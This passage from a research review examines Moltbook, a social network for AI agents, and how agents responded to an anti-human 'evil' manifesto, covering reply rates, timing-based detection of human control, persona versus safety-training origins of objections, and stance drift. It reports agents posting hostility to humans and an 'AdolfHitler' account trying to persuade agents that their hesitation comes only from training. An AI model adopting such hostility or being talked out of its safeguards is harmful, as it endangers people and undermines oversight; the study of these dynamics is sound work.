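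Agents that returned to a thread after being challenged often addressed the criticism. The researchers looked closely at 100 of the clearer Moltbook challenges, and only nine had any later comment beneath them. In eight of those nine, the challenged author had commented. Two language models acting as judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed that four of the eight discussions contained a real repair, such as a concession or new evidence. In three others, the author had offered a joke about Unix errors, vague flattery, or praise mixed with self-promotion. The judges disagreed about the last one. Eight cases are very few, but they suggest that agents could write corrections but didn't return to the thread to do so.

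Searching for repair phrases missed many repairs on both sites, so the judges also read all the Moltbook challenges and 500 from Reddit. GPT-5.4 found repairs after 2.4% of the Moltbook challenges and 47.4% of the Reddit ones. Claude was stricter and found them after 1.5% on Moltbook and 22.2% on Reddit.

Agents were almost as unlikely to return after an ordinary reply as after an objection, so they weren't avoiding criticism in particular. Even on Reddit, posters returned only slightly more often after a challenge than after another reply at a similar depth in the same thread (43.5% against 37.4%). Most of the gap in return rates between the sites exists because people on Reddit hold conversations and agents on Moltbook seldom did. An agent's silence after an objection is therefore poor evidence that it had read the objection and remained unconvinced.

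### How reliable is the 1.2%?

The program was much worse at recognising challenges on Moltbook than on Reddit. When GPT-5.4 checked a sample, it confirmed 66% of the Reddit challenges but only 22% of the Moltbook ones. If that rate holds for the full set, about 220 of the 1,005 challenges the program flagged on Moltbook were genuine.

The paper gives a Moltbook exchange as an example of a substantive challenge that met with silence, but the supposed challenge begins, "It implies three things for ethical AI development", and reads more like an elaboration of the previous comment than an objection to it. The program may have selected it because it contains "stop" and "rules", since "stop" and "rule" were both search terms.

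If every return followed a genuine challenge, the corrected return rates would be about 5.5% on Moltbook and 62% on Reddit. The Reddit rate would then be about 11 times the Moltbook rate, not 34 times.

Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. There were eight returns in the sample of 100, a rate of 8%, but the paper gives a rate of 1.5% for the full set of 231 clearer challenges, which would be only three or four authors. It doesn't explain the discrepancy. Even at 8%, Moltbook authors returned less than a fifth as often as Reddit authors did after similarly clear challenges (44.5%). So the gap is real, though the 1.2% figure is probably too precise and may be too low.

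Moltbook's newness doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers looked only at each subreddit's first six months, authors still returned after 39.6% of challenges.

### A test of whether models respond to criticism they can see

Zhang, Chu and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether the models or the forum were responsible. They wrote five short exchanges, each with a claim and a challenge to it, and had a model write the claimant's next reply in ten personas. The model was shown the challenge in half of the runs and told only that a reply existed in the rest. The researchers also varied whether a system message notified the model that another user had replied to its post, and whether the prompt suggested that the conversation would continue. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, gpt-oss-20B and GPT-5.4, and collected 48,000 replies.

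All four models used repair phrases more often when the challenge was visible to them. The increase ranged from 7 percentage points for gpt-oss-20B at one setting to 42 for Llama. GPT-5.4 used such a phrase in about 41% of its replies when the challenge was visible and 8% when it wasn't. Notification raised the rate by only about 4 points for GPT-5.4 and by much more for gpt-oss-20B and Qwen, but slightly reduced it for Llama. Suggesting that the conversation would continue made little difference.

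The criticism itself prompted the repair phrases, not just the extra text in the prompt. When an uncritical comment of the same length on the same topic replaced the challenge, GPT-5.4's rate fell to 7.3%, about the same as when it saw no comment.

Models answer a criticism better after reading it, which is unsurprising. The phrase count is also a rough measure. Gpt-oss-20B used a repair phrase in 22–28% of replies when it had neither seen the challenge nor received a notification, so the program probably counted some routine politeness as repair.

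A bigger limitation is that the researchers asked for a reply in every run, so the experiment couldn't test whether an agent would return to a thread on its own, which is the step that failed on Moltbook. The experiment does support the view that agents would have answered more criticism if they had seen it, but it can't show why they didn't see it. Moltbook's checklist is one likely reason. Eziz suggests others, including how the site ranked comments and how owners scheduled their agents. Many agents had also stopped running. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents with at least five recorded actions had gone quiet more than two days before data collection ended.

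The test exchanges covered ordinary topics such as philosophy and computer building. An agent whose owner has told it to play a villain might reply to an objection with more abuse.

### What this means for the manifesto

Most objections to the manifesto were probably direct replies to the post. The challenge study mainly covers disputes between commenters, so it is more relevant that post authors commented in only 8.6% of their own threads. "Evil" may have been more attentive than most, but the published quotations include no answer from it. There is also no sign that it softened its views. Its other popular post, "The Silicon Zoo", was also hostile to humans, though nobody has established whether "evil" had read any objections before writing it.

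Other agents probably left most of the objections unanswered. If the thread held the estimated 222 defensive replies, and agents answered them as often as they answered other comments in Holtz's data, about 14 got a response. At the rate Eziz found in philosophy communities, four would have.

An agent that opened the thread might not have received a particular objection. Holtz found that Moltbook's programming interface returned at most 1,000 comments per post, about a third of the manifesto's eventual total. Profwhiskers' defence of humans was therefore probably one of thousands of separate comments, nearly all responding to the post and few read by other commenters.

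The audience for that defence was most likely human. The only readers known to have noticed individual objections are the people who wrote about them, and their articles reported a few of the objections to people who had never visited Moltbook. Learning that some agents had opposed the manifesto may have made the episode less alarming to those people, but it did nothing to restrain "evil".

The order of comments might show whether an objection changed the tone of the thread. But the archive Eziz used has no comments for nearly 42 hours soon after the manifesto appeared, from late morning on 31 January to early on 2 February (UTC), although posts continued throughout. A researcher would need another collection to reconstruct the thread.

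### Agents that read without commenting

An objection that nobody answers can still affect its readers in ways that a count of replies wouldn't measure. A language model's output depends on the text it is given, so an agent that reads a good rebuttal along with the manifesto may be less likely to endorse the manifesto. It might vote differently, decide not to post a sympathetic comment, or leave the thread.

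Some evidence links early comments to later ones. Feng and colleagues looked for open antagonism between agents. When a post was antagonistic, 13.7% of the comments below it were too, compared with 3.6% under other posts. When an early comment was antagonistic, 25.9% of later comments were too, compared with 11.1% otherwise. If agents were following each other's example, one mocking reply to "evil" could have encouraged more. But a post may also provoke both early and late commenters, even if none of them reads the others' comments.

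Ben Chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, found little sign of lasting influence in data that run to 6 May. Negative posts drew 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones, but 53% of agents' replies to negative content were neutral and only 30% were negative. The mood of one day's posts was no more closely related to the mood of the next day's comments than to that of the same day's comments. However, mood is a poor guide to whether an agent agreed with a post, because a cheerful endorsement of the manifesto and a warm defence of humans could both count as positive. Daily averages for the whole site would also hide the effect of a single rebuttal.

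These studies cover only agents that wrote something. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) contains a few hints about the rest. Six participants asked their agents a set of questions, and the answers included "I only see the feed" and "Most of what I draft never posts." An agent that sees only the feed could find the manifesto without seeing any of the objections below it. Unposted drafts would be a good place to look for an objection's influence, but a model's description of its own habits isn't reliable.

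Moltbook's server logs could provide much better evidence if they record which agents loaded a thread and when. A researcher could compare agents that loaded it shortly before a prominent objection appeared with agents that loaded it shortly after, and look at their later posts and votes. Many agents visit on a timer, so whether they loaded the thread before or after the objection should have little to do with their views. Owners could also share their agents' session records and memory files, which would show whether an agent received the objection and kept a note of it.

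An experiment would give clearer evidence. Researchers could give agents copies of the manifesto thread, with the objections removed from half of them. They could let each agent comment, vote or do nothing, then ask it about the manifesto on a later visit. If the agents that saw the objections, including those that posted nothing, were less sympathetic to the manifesto, the objections on Moltbook may have done some good even though "evil" never answered them.

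## Were the objections the product of safety training, a persona or a human's instructions?

Nobody can yet say why any particular agent objected, because a Moltbook comment doesn't show whether safety training, a persona or a human's instructions shaped it. Researchers have tried to separate agents' own behaviour from their owners' influence, mostly to explain the anti-human posts, but the same doubts apply to the replies.

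### Where a pro-human reply could come from

There are five main possibilities, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Safety training | Agents with unrelated owners and ordinary persona files object in similar terms, and still object after a researcher changes the file |
| Persona file | An agent takes the same line in thread after thread, and stops when its owner rewrites the file |
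| Moltbook's own instructions | Agents speak warmly of their owners in wording close to the site's files, and do so less if the site changes those files |
| An owner's direct order | The objection appears off the agent's usual schedule and may not resemble its other comments |
| A person posting by hand | The objection reads like its human author, and long comments never arrive within a second of each other |

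These causes can combine. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expected the site to contain human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on a subject that a human had chosen. The last kind is hard to attribute to one cause, because when an owner tells an agent to answer a manifesto, the position the agent takes may still come from the model.

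A model could also have learned to defend humans before safety training, from human writing that includes many stories about robot uprisings and people arguing with the robots. In the same article, Ethan Mollick says that an agent told to post on Moltbook will write something like a Reddit comment with AI tropes. "Evil" and profwhiskers could both be playing stock parts in such a story. To attribute the objections to safety training in particular, a researcher would have to show that the same model objects less often without it, and the forum doesn't allow that comparison.

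### Li's timing method

The best-known attempt to detect human involvement is Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion*, which uses the timing of agents' posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, but an owner may prompt it at any time. Li measures the unevenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an author's posts divided by the mean gap.

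Suppose one agent's posts are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours apart. The mean gap is four hours and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the coefficient is about 0.18. Another agent's posts are 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours apart. The mean is also four hours, but the standard deviation is about 4.6, so the coefficient is about 1.16. Li takes a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign that an agent is running by itself and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Values in between are ambiguous.

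Li published a first version on 7 February. The revised version, published five days later, used more data and a higher minimum number of posts, and the results changed a good deal.

| | 7 February | 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest posts an author needed for a score | 3 | 5 |
| Authors scored | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Scores below 0.5 | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Scores from 0.5 to 1.0 | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Scores above 1.0 | 36.8% | 54.8% |
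| Anti-human share of posts before the site's shutdown | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| Anti-human share after the restart | 0.14% | 0.06% |
| Anti-human content found at the top level | 96.6% | 97.1% |

Li also looked for the first author to post about each of six viral subjects, including consciousness, the lobster religion and hostility to humans. None scored below 0.5, and Li concludes that the famous posts were mostly human performances. But only four of the six had posted enough to receive a score in the first version. Among four scored authors picked at random, the chance that none fell below 0.5 would be 29%, or 51% with the revised shares. The result would therefore be unsurprising even if viral authors were no different from others.

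The first anti-human author scored 0.881, which is ambiguous by Li's cut-offs, so the first version called the origin of anti-human content "mixed". The revised version gives the same score but counts the origin as human, because Li added a second test. Under that test, a subject counts as probably human-seeded if its share of posts fell by more than half after the restart.

### What the restart can show

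The second test relies on a security failure at Moltbook. The site went offline after researchers at Wiz found its database open to anyone. When it returned on 3 February, it had cancelled every agent's login token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reasons that posts which needed constant human effort would then become rarer, and anti-human posts fell further than posts on any of the other five subjects.

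However, every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, including agents that had run unattended for days. The fall may reflect only which owners did so. In the revised data, 474 of the 629 authors that Li had first classed as autonomous (75.4%) posted nothing in the later period, so a subject could fade because the agents interested in it had stopped running. Li also says that human-influenced agents came back first. If people were behind the anti-human posts, the early return of these agents should have kept such posts common, at least for a while.

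Other subjects also became less common. Posts containing phrases such as "my human" fell from 17.2% to 4.4%, and Li doesn't attribute those posts to people's direct orders.

The search terms make the fall harder still to interpret. Li counted a post as anti-human if it contained one of a few words or phrases, including "obsolete" and "humans are". A post that said "humans are worth defending" would count, and so might a complaint about obsolete software. Some of the fall could therefore reflect fewer posts defending humans. The slogan "No more humans", which a script posted thousands of times on 31 January, contains none of the listed terms.

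The 96.6% is also weaker evidence than it seems for Li's conclusion that people broadcast anti-human content in new posts and that agents didn't spread it in conversation. Direct replies to posts made up 93.8% of all comments on the site, and Li's definition of depth appears to put them at the top level too. If it does, content on almost any subject would be mostly at the top level.

### Irregular agents and regular humans

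The shutdown may also have distorted the scores. If an agent posted every four hours and its owner reconnected it as soon as the site returned, its record might contain seven gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours, the length that Li gives for the shutdown. Its coefficient would be about 1.47, well inside the human-influenced range. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the gap caused by the shutdown.

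If the long gap stayed in the data, it undermines Li's main check on the method. Li found that 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, and treats this as proof that the scores detect human involvement. But any agent that had posted before the shutdown and came straight back would tend to look irregular. When Li scored authors only on their posts from 3 to 6 February, excluding the shutdown, 47.9% looked autonomous. The revised paper explains this by saying heartbeat-driven agents resumed before their owners did, which contradicts its claim that human-influenced agents returned first.

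Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. The start and end times in Li's methods section are nearly 68 hours apart, but the archive Eziz used contains posts from throughout that period. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks, with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that it may contain errors.

The first version also checked the method against ownership and content. Authors with irregular timing were more likely to have owners with no followers on X, and their posts contained more advertising and other signs of prompting. Both associations disappeared in the larger collection. Li now says that timing, content and ownership measure different things. That may be true, but the restart is now the main support for the method.

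Irregular timing has many innocent causes. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, notes that an agent may wake off schedule because another agent mentioned it, or because the site refused a request and the software retried later. Its owner may have closed the laptop or run out of paid model use. An agent can also wake on time and decide not to post. Lewis treats regular timing as good evidence of automation, but irregular timing as only a hint.

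Lewis looks instead for text that arrives faster than anyone could type it. Eudaemon_0, the agent that campaigned for encrypted messages, once published comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a millisecond apart. The two methods seem to give different results for at least one agent. Li classed the agent that wrote the first post on consciousness as irregular, and thought the text, which discussed error correction in several fields, looked carefully composed by a human. That agent was almost certainly Dominus, which had a post called "Error Correction is Everywhere". Lewis found that on the same night Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one.

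Such signatures show that software submitted the comments, but Lewis goes too far in saying that they rule out human puppeteering. A person could still have told the agent what to argue, or written the text earlier and queued it.

Regular timing has the same limit. If an owner writes "defend humanity whenever someone attacks it" in the persona file and then leaves the agent alone, its posts may all arrive on schedule, and Li's method would then classify it as autonomous. Even a perfect version of the method would only help to separate direct orders and hand-posting from the other three explanations, and couldn't distinguish safety training from a persona file.

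### How much of this applies to the objectors

Any reason to suspect that a person wrote the manifesto applies equally to the replies. The site's programming interface accepted text from whoever held an agent's key, and Gal Nagli of Wiz told Huamani that there was no way to check whether an agent or a person had written a post. The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?* describes an X user who published screenshots of themselves directing a bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity", and a person could just as easily have directed a bot to post in favor of saving humanity.

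Someone who wanted an alarming screenshot had a reason to post a manifesto, while a sensible reply among thousands of comments would have drawn little attention, so hand-written objections are somewhat less likely than hand-written threats. But an owner shocked by the manifesto might well have told an agent to answer it.

Li's scores can't establish whether the objections came from safety training, a persona or a human's instructions, because the revised method uses only posts and most objections were comments. The method also leaves out the 82% of authors with fewer than five posts, so an agent that commented often but rarely posted would have no score.

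Astral Codex Ten describes a more direct, though informal, check in which its author asked a Claude agent to take part in Moltbook and found that its comments looked much like the other comments there. The author also argues that people can't have supplied every comment word for word, because too many arrived too quickly. It's therefore plausible that models wrote most of the ordinary comments, including many objections. But the author doesn't report sending the agent to a hostile thread, and warns that a human may have prompted any particularly interesting post.

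A few busy accounts could also have distorted the counts of objections. Four of them, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of those in Li's first collection. Of their comments with a readable timestamp, 99.8% were posted on 5 February. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and Li concludes that one person ran all four. In the revised paper, Li found that their comments were more varied than other accounts' and concedes that this is evidence against a single operator.

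This matters most for the pooled reply rates from Zhang and colleagues, whose archive also ends on 5 February. The manifesto's thread was probably less affected, because the manifesto had been up for days and had far more votes than the posts these accounts usually targeted. Between 97% and 99% of those posts had fewer than ten upvotes, and they were usually minutes old.

Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, found similar concentration in the spring. They used a model to identify posts that spoke for AI agents as a group, for instance by saying what agents were owed or threatened by. Only 26 of 227 authors wrote any such posts, and two authors wrote 44% of them. A second model rechecked a sample and confirmed only 38% of the first model's positive labels, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, the study shows how a few authors can make a community appear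 to hold an opinion. Cha and Kim add that a few busy accounts with suggestive prompts, or with training that inclined them to such talk, would have produced the same pattern.

One owner could run many of the objecting agents, so the number of owners would be better evidence of a trained disposition than the number of agents.

### What can we tell about profwhiskers?

No published account identifies profwhiskers' owner, persona file or model. The reporters who quoted the agent don't seem to have contacted its owner, and persona files are private.

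An agent named profwhiskers called cats "iconic tbh" in its defence of humanity. The name and wording are a small clue that it was playing a persona, perhaps a professor who is also a cat. The comment's capital letters and slang would fit such a character, and assistants don't usually write that way by default.

If the persona file only asked for a chatty, cat-loving academic, the decision to defend humans may have come from the model. But the file could equally have asked for an agent that adores people. The unnamed agent's refusal to engage is slightly more likely to have come from safety training, because its reply shows no obvious character, though its owner could also have given it a cautious rule.

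Someone could interview profwhiskers' owner about how they instructed the agent, as *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* did with other owners. That interview and a copy of the persona file from January would reveal more about the source of the objections than any analysis of timestamps.

### "My human"

Moltbook's instructions explain part of the friendly tone, but probably little of the opposition to the manifesto. Its skill file suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today", so Li classed talk of "my human" as suggested by the platform.

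The file can't account for all of it. Only 0.33% of the posts in Li's revised collection closely followed the suggestion about helping a human, a far smaller share than used the phrase "my human". Many agents may have picked up the phrase from the file and used it for their own purposes, or copied it from each other. Li attributes the phrase's decline after the restart to a temporary disruption of the site's suggestions. Lewis found the same sentence still in the file in July, so the disruption can't have permanently changed the text.

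However, the suggestion doesn't cover hostile posts or humanity in general, so it would be a weak explanation for an agent's praise of the people who built the pyramids.

OpenClaw's default persona file may have had a more general influence. The version that *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* reproduces describes the agent as a guest with access to someone's life, who should treat that access with respect. It also includes a line saying the agent is "allowed to disagree". Both lines would make an objection to the manifesto a little more likely, so even if an agent's file was unedited, its objection doesn't reflect its training alone.

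### The closest thing to a controlled test

There seems to be no published test in which known models with a neutral persona are shown posts like the manifesto. *Behavioral Determinants* comes closest. It ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week in the spring, with about 400 sessions per agent. It changed the persona file for four agents, the model for another four and the operating rules for another four. The remaining agent was a control that used Gemini 2.5 Flash and the default files.

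They measured disagreement by counting phrases such as "I disagree", "however" and "but", and dividing by the number of sentences.

| What the researchers changed | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 10.8 |
| Persona file | 3.2 (Oracle), 7.7 (Mirror), 10.6 (Explainer), 32.7 (Contrarian) |
| Model | 13.6 (Qwen 3.6 Plus), 15.4 (GPT 5.4), 16.3 (Claude Opus 4.7), 20.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
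| Operating rules | 4.8 to 7.0, across four sets of rules |

With the same underlying model, the most argumentative persona used about ten times as many of these phrases as the most reserved one. When the researchers swapped in four different models, usage varied by a factor of about 1.5. This supports 10a Labs' description of a Moltbook agent as "more like a programmable persona than an independent actor", at least in style.

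The comparison favours personas as the explanation, since the researchers designed one persona to argue and another to say very little. Each condition also had only one agent, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. The control was told to engage according to its persona file, while the four agents with other models were told only to engage with the platform. All four scored above the control, and this slight difference in prompts may be part of the reason.

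How often an agent says "but" doesn't show whether it would defend humans. A contrarian agent might contradict "evil", then contradict profwhiskers for defending humans. The study doesn't show how often any of the 13 agents met an anti-human post or how they responded. Safety training might have little effect on how often a model says "however" and a large effect on whether it will endorse genocide.

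A better test would use the same setup with a copy of the manifesto in the feed. Researchers could run each model many times with blank, friendly and villainous persona files, and record whether it objected, agreed or moved on. If models with blank files nearly always objected, a trained disposition would be the natural explanation. If many still objected while playing villains, that disposition would be strong enough to persist even when an owner tried to remove it. Running an open-weight model with and without its safety training would then show how much that training contributed to the objections.

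### Influence without instructions

An owner can also shape an agent without meaning to. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched 10,659 agents with their owners' accounts on X and compared 43 features of their writing, including topics, moral language, emotion and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. This was also true of agents with no public bio, and agent-owner pairs that were similar in one kind of feature tended to be similar in others. The researchers think agents pick up these traits through everyday work, from sources such as their owners' messages and files.

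If that is right, an agent whose owner often writes about kindness might object to the manifesto even if nobody told it to. Astral Codex Ten described a similar case, in which an agent that reminded an Indonesian-speaking family to pray then commented on other agents' posts from an Islamic perspective.

But an agent without a public bio may still have a detailed private persona file, and Luo and colleagues couldn't see those files. Some of the resemblance could also come from owners who dictated posts or wrote them by hand. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that an owner's identity had no measurable effect on an agent's behaviour. But they had less information about owners, since 71.1% of those in their data had a default picture and no bio. Luo and colleagues compared what owners wrote, which makes their finding more convincing.

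### Why the forum can't rank the models

We can't tell from the forum's data whether Claude, GPT or some other model objected most often. That would be useful to know because their developers train them differently. The profiles that Luo and colleagues collected contain an agent's name, bio, creation date, follower count and linked X account, but not its model. OpenClaw works with almost any model, and an owner can switch models at any time. An agent called Pith, for example, posted about its move to Kimi.

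Counting objections from agents that name their model wouldn't show which models were more likely to object, because some models were much more common than others. According to one thread on the site, 90% of the agents were Claude. If that were true of 1,000 agents that read the manifesto, and 5% of the Claude agents objected compared with 10% of the rest, Claude agents would account for 45 of the 55 objections, or 82%, despite being half as likely to object.

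Guessing the model from an agent's writing would be unreliable too. In the experiment with 13 agents, changing the persona file alone moved the average length of a post or comment from 9 words to 261.

Even a complete list of which model each agent used wouldn't show whether safety training caused the objections, because owners don't choose models at random. Someone running a thousand spam accounts will probably pick a cheap model, and someone who wants a thoughtful companion may pay for an expensive one. The cheap model would then appear to ignore the manifesto more often because its owner had asked it only to advertise a token.

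## Did agents' stance shift as they spent time on the forum?

No published study documents an agent that first opposed or ignored hostile views of humans on Moltbook and later adopted them, but nobody seems to have looked for one systematically. Researchers have measured whether agents' topics, wording and mood changed over time, and an agent could change all three while its view of humans stayed the same.

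### Comparing agents with their earlier selves

The most detailed attempt to answer this question is *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* by Li, Li and Zhou (2026). (Neither Li wrote *The Moltbook Illusion*.) They analyzed 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from Moltbook's launch to 8 February to see whether contact with other agents changed what an agent wrote. They converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. The average of an agent's embeddings roughly summarizes what it writes about.

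For the first test, the researchers split the posts of each agent with at least ten posts into an earlier and a later half, then measured the distance between the averages of the two halves. Most agents moved only a little, and those that posted most moved least. The agents that did move went in unrelated directions, and were as likely to move away from the forum's average as towards it.

Busy agents' stances looked stable partly because their averages covered more posts. An agent with ten posts has only five in each half, so one unusual post can shift the average considerably. Unusual posts mostly cancel out for an agent with 100 posts, which has 50 in each half.

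The second test was about whether votes influenced what agents posted next. The researchers took an agent's posts in consecutive groups of, for example, ten. In each group, they picked out the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring posts, then checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer to the high-scoring ones and further from the low-scoring ones. On average they were not, and shuffling the scores at random gave almost the same results.

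The third test was whether an agent's posts became more like a post it had commented on. The researchers compared the 20 or so posts the agent wrote before the comment with the same number afterwards. The average change in similarity was about zero, and it was much the same for randomly chosen posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

Li and colleagues call this "interaction without influence" and suggest that what an agent writes about depends on its model or initial prompt. That would be reassuring if it also applied to agents' values, but each test would miss important changes.

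| Test | A change it could detect | A change it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier posts against later ones | An agent turns from coding tips to human extinction | An agent keeps writing about humans but switches sides |
| Next posts against high and low scorers | An agent writes more on subjects that earned it votes | An agent grows hostile after seeing other agents' hostile posts do well |
| Posts before and after a comment | An agent takes up the manifesto's subject after commenting on it | An agent reads the manifesto, says nothing and is persuaded |

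The main problem is that embeddings capture subject much better than stance. "Humans deserve to survive" and "Humans don't deserve to survive" would probably get similar embeddings, so an agent that moved from the first to the second would hardly seem to have changed. The third test could even get the direction of a shift wrong. If profwhiskers had objected to the manifesto and then spent a week defending humanity, its posts would have moved closer to the manifesto's subject, and the test would have counted that as influence.

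The tests also cover only a minority of very active agents. At the group sizes given, an agent needed at least 20 posts for the second test and about 40 for the third, while authors in this collection averaged about 7.5. More than half of Moltbook's posts never received an upvote, so many groups of ten must have had little or no difference between their "best" and "worst" posts, leaving agents little or no feedback to learn from.

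Even with an average near zero, a few agents may have come to share the manifesto's views. If one in 200 had, these results would look the same.

### Drift away from stated personas

Feng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They compared each agent's posts with the description on its public profile. Of 9,214 agents with a long enough description and at least three posts, 71% wrote posts less like their description after their most upvoted post than before it. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. They interpret this as social rewards pulling agents away from their identities.

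There are simpler explanations. New agents often began by introducing themselves, and an introduction resembles a profile. Later posts would then resemble the profile less wherever the researchers divided the timeline, and they don't report a comparison with a randomly chosen dividing point. Token-minting posts, which made up 57.2% of the collection, may also have contributed, because minting code doesn't resemble a profile. The researchers don't mention excluding these posts when they describe the comparison.

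A second analysis, of agents active for at least seven days, found that the similarity between their profiles and everything they had written so far fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. But posts and comments matched at random with other agents' profiles had a median similarity of 0.491. Even on the first day, these agents' writing was barely more similar to their own profiles than to other agents', so it reflected little of their personas from the start.

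The two groups' findings can both be true, because an agent can keep writing about the same things while ignoring its profile. Neither finding shows which way an agent's opinion of humans moved. An agent with a gardening profile would count as drifting whether it began defending humanity or calling for its extinction.

### Friendly agents with few lasting contacts

People often change their views through repeated contact with the same group, and agents on Moltbook had little of that. In the archive that Zhang and colleagues studied, pairs of agents that interacted did so 2.3 times on average, and only 4.1% of those pairs interacted in both directions. Brach and colleagues saw no sign that agents followed one another or commented regularly on particular authors' posts, and little evidence of lasting memory or commitments between them. An agent that meets "evil" only once is less likely to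 change its stance than one that argues with it every day.

Brach and colleagues also found that posts were mostly neutral or friendly in tone, with little variation between communities. They attribute the tone to training that rewards agreeable text, and argue that the social environment was too limited to override it. This consistency fits their explanation, but tone is a poor guide to what an agent thinks of humans.

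They suggest that the site might still have changed agents through a loop in which agreeable posts earn upvotes and agents then seek more approval. Li and colleagues' vote test gives this little support. If the loop existed, its effect on hostility would depend on whom the agents were trying to please, since an agent seeking approval in the manifesto's thread could agree with "evil" as easily as with profwhiskers.

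There is also little sign that agents shared a memory of particular posts. Li and colleagues published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received recommendations of real accounts or posts. The manifesto may have been far better known among human readers than among agents on the forum.

### The fall in average sentiment

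Zhang and colleagues report the strongest apparent sign of erosion, a fall in average sentiment on Moltbook from 0.62 to about 0.10 within 48 hours. They don't explain how they scored sentiment, but such scores usually run from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). On that scale, the forum's average went from positive to roughly neutral and never became hostile.

Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, found a gentler decline in an early version of the same archive. They averaged the scores of two programs that rate a text mainly by its words. The daily average was 0.454 on 28 January, 0.340 on the 29th, 0.266 on the 30th and 0.257 on the 31st, a total fall of 43%. Different scoring may explain why Zhang and colleagues found a steeper drop. Zhang and colleagues also used a 12-hour rolling average, which is unstable when there are few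 posts, as there may have been on 28 January, when Li and colleagues counted only 19 agents active in comment threads.

The fall may have happened because agents already on the forum became more negative, or because less cheerful agents joined them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation. They compare the fall to "Eternal September", the influx of newcomers that changed the tone of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, from 1993 onwards. But they don't report sentiment separately for early agents and newcomers.

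New arrivals alone would be enough to lower the forum's average sentiment. Suppose 20 agents write one post each on the first day, with an average sentiment of 0.62. Two days later, 980 newcomers with an average of 0.09 have joined, and everyone writes one post. The overall average falls to about 0.10, even if the original 20 agents still average 0.62.

| | 20 early agents | 980 newcomers | Forum average |
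|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 0.62 | – | 0.62 |
| Third day, early agents unchanged | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Third day, early agents as negative as possible | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

In the second row, the average falls from 0.62 to 0.10 even though no agent has changed. The third row shows that the average would barely change even if the early agents' mood collapsed completely, because newcomers outnumber them 49 to one.

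The real growth was nearly as lopsided. Li and colleagues counted 205 active agents on 29 January and 6,753 on 31 January. If each had posted once on the 31st, the forum's average would have been only about 0.05 lower with all 205 early agents at −1 than with all of them still at 0.62. The published averages therefore give almost no evidence about whether the first agents changed.

The newcomers were not necessarily gloomy either. Spam made of code or links tends to score about zero. If 84% of posts were neutral spam and the rest still averaged 0.62, the overall average would be 0.10 even with no negative posts.

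Some newcomers arrived hostile. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says that two of the most manipulative accounts, "AdolfHitler" and "TheHackerMan", "were instructed to have this behaviour". This is presumably an inference from their posts, since owners' instructions are private, but it is a reasonable one. An agent with such instructions would make the forum more hostile even though nobody had converted it.

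The "AdolfHitler" account also tried to convert others. In one comment that Riegler and Gautam quote, it told readers, "The hesitation you feel right now is not YOUR judgment", and blamed that hesitation on training. The account wrote 18 of the 21 posts and comments that matched the researchers' patterns for manipulation. Riegler and Gautam describe such techniques as effective, but they counted attempts and give no example of an agent changing its mind or obeying.

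The timing of the decline also fits the arrival of new agents better than gradual persuasion. Riegler and Gautam's average had almost levelled off by 31 January, just as the manifesto was spreading, but gradual persuasion should have kept lowering it. Anti-human posts became rarer after the site restarted in early February, although the restart also changed which agents were active.

### How forum text can change an agent

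Reading Moltbook doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers developers set during training. An agent's behavior can still change, because the model's output also depends on the text the agent's software gives it. Forum text can enter that input in three ways, each lasting longer than the one before.

The first is the agent's current context, which is all the text the model can read when it writes. After an agent opens the manifesto, its context contains "evil" along with the persona file and the owner's messages. In the version of OpenClaw used for *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, a session continued from one scheduled visit to the next and could hold 128,000 to 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the model. When it filled up, the software replaced older material with a summary. A hostile thread could therefore stay in the context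 for many visits, and the summary might preserve some of it after that.

In Xu and colleagues' count, a handful of commenters used insults like "meatbags" for the first time under posts that contained them. This is the closest thing to a documented shift in agents' views of humans, but nobody has reported whether those commenters kept using the words elsewhere.

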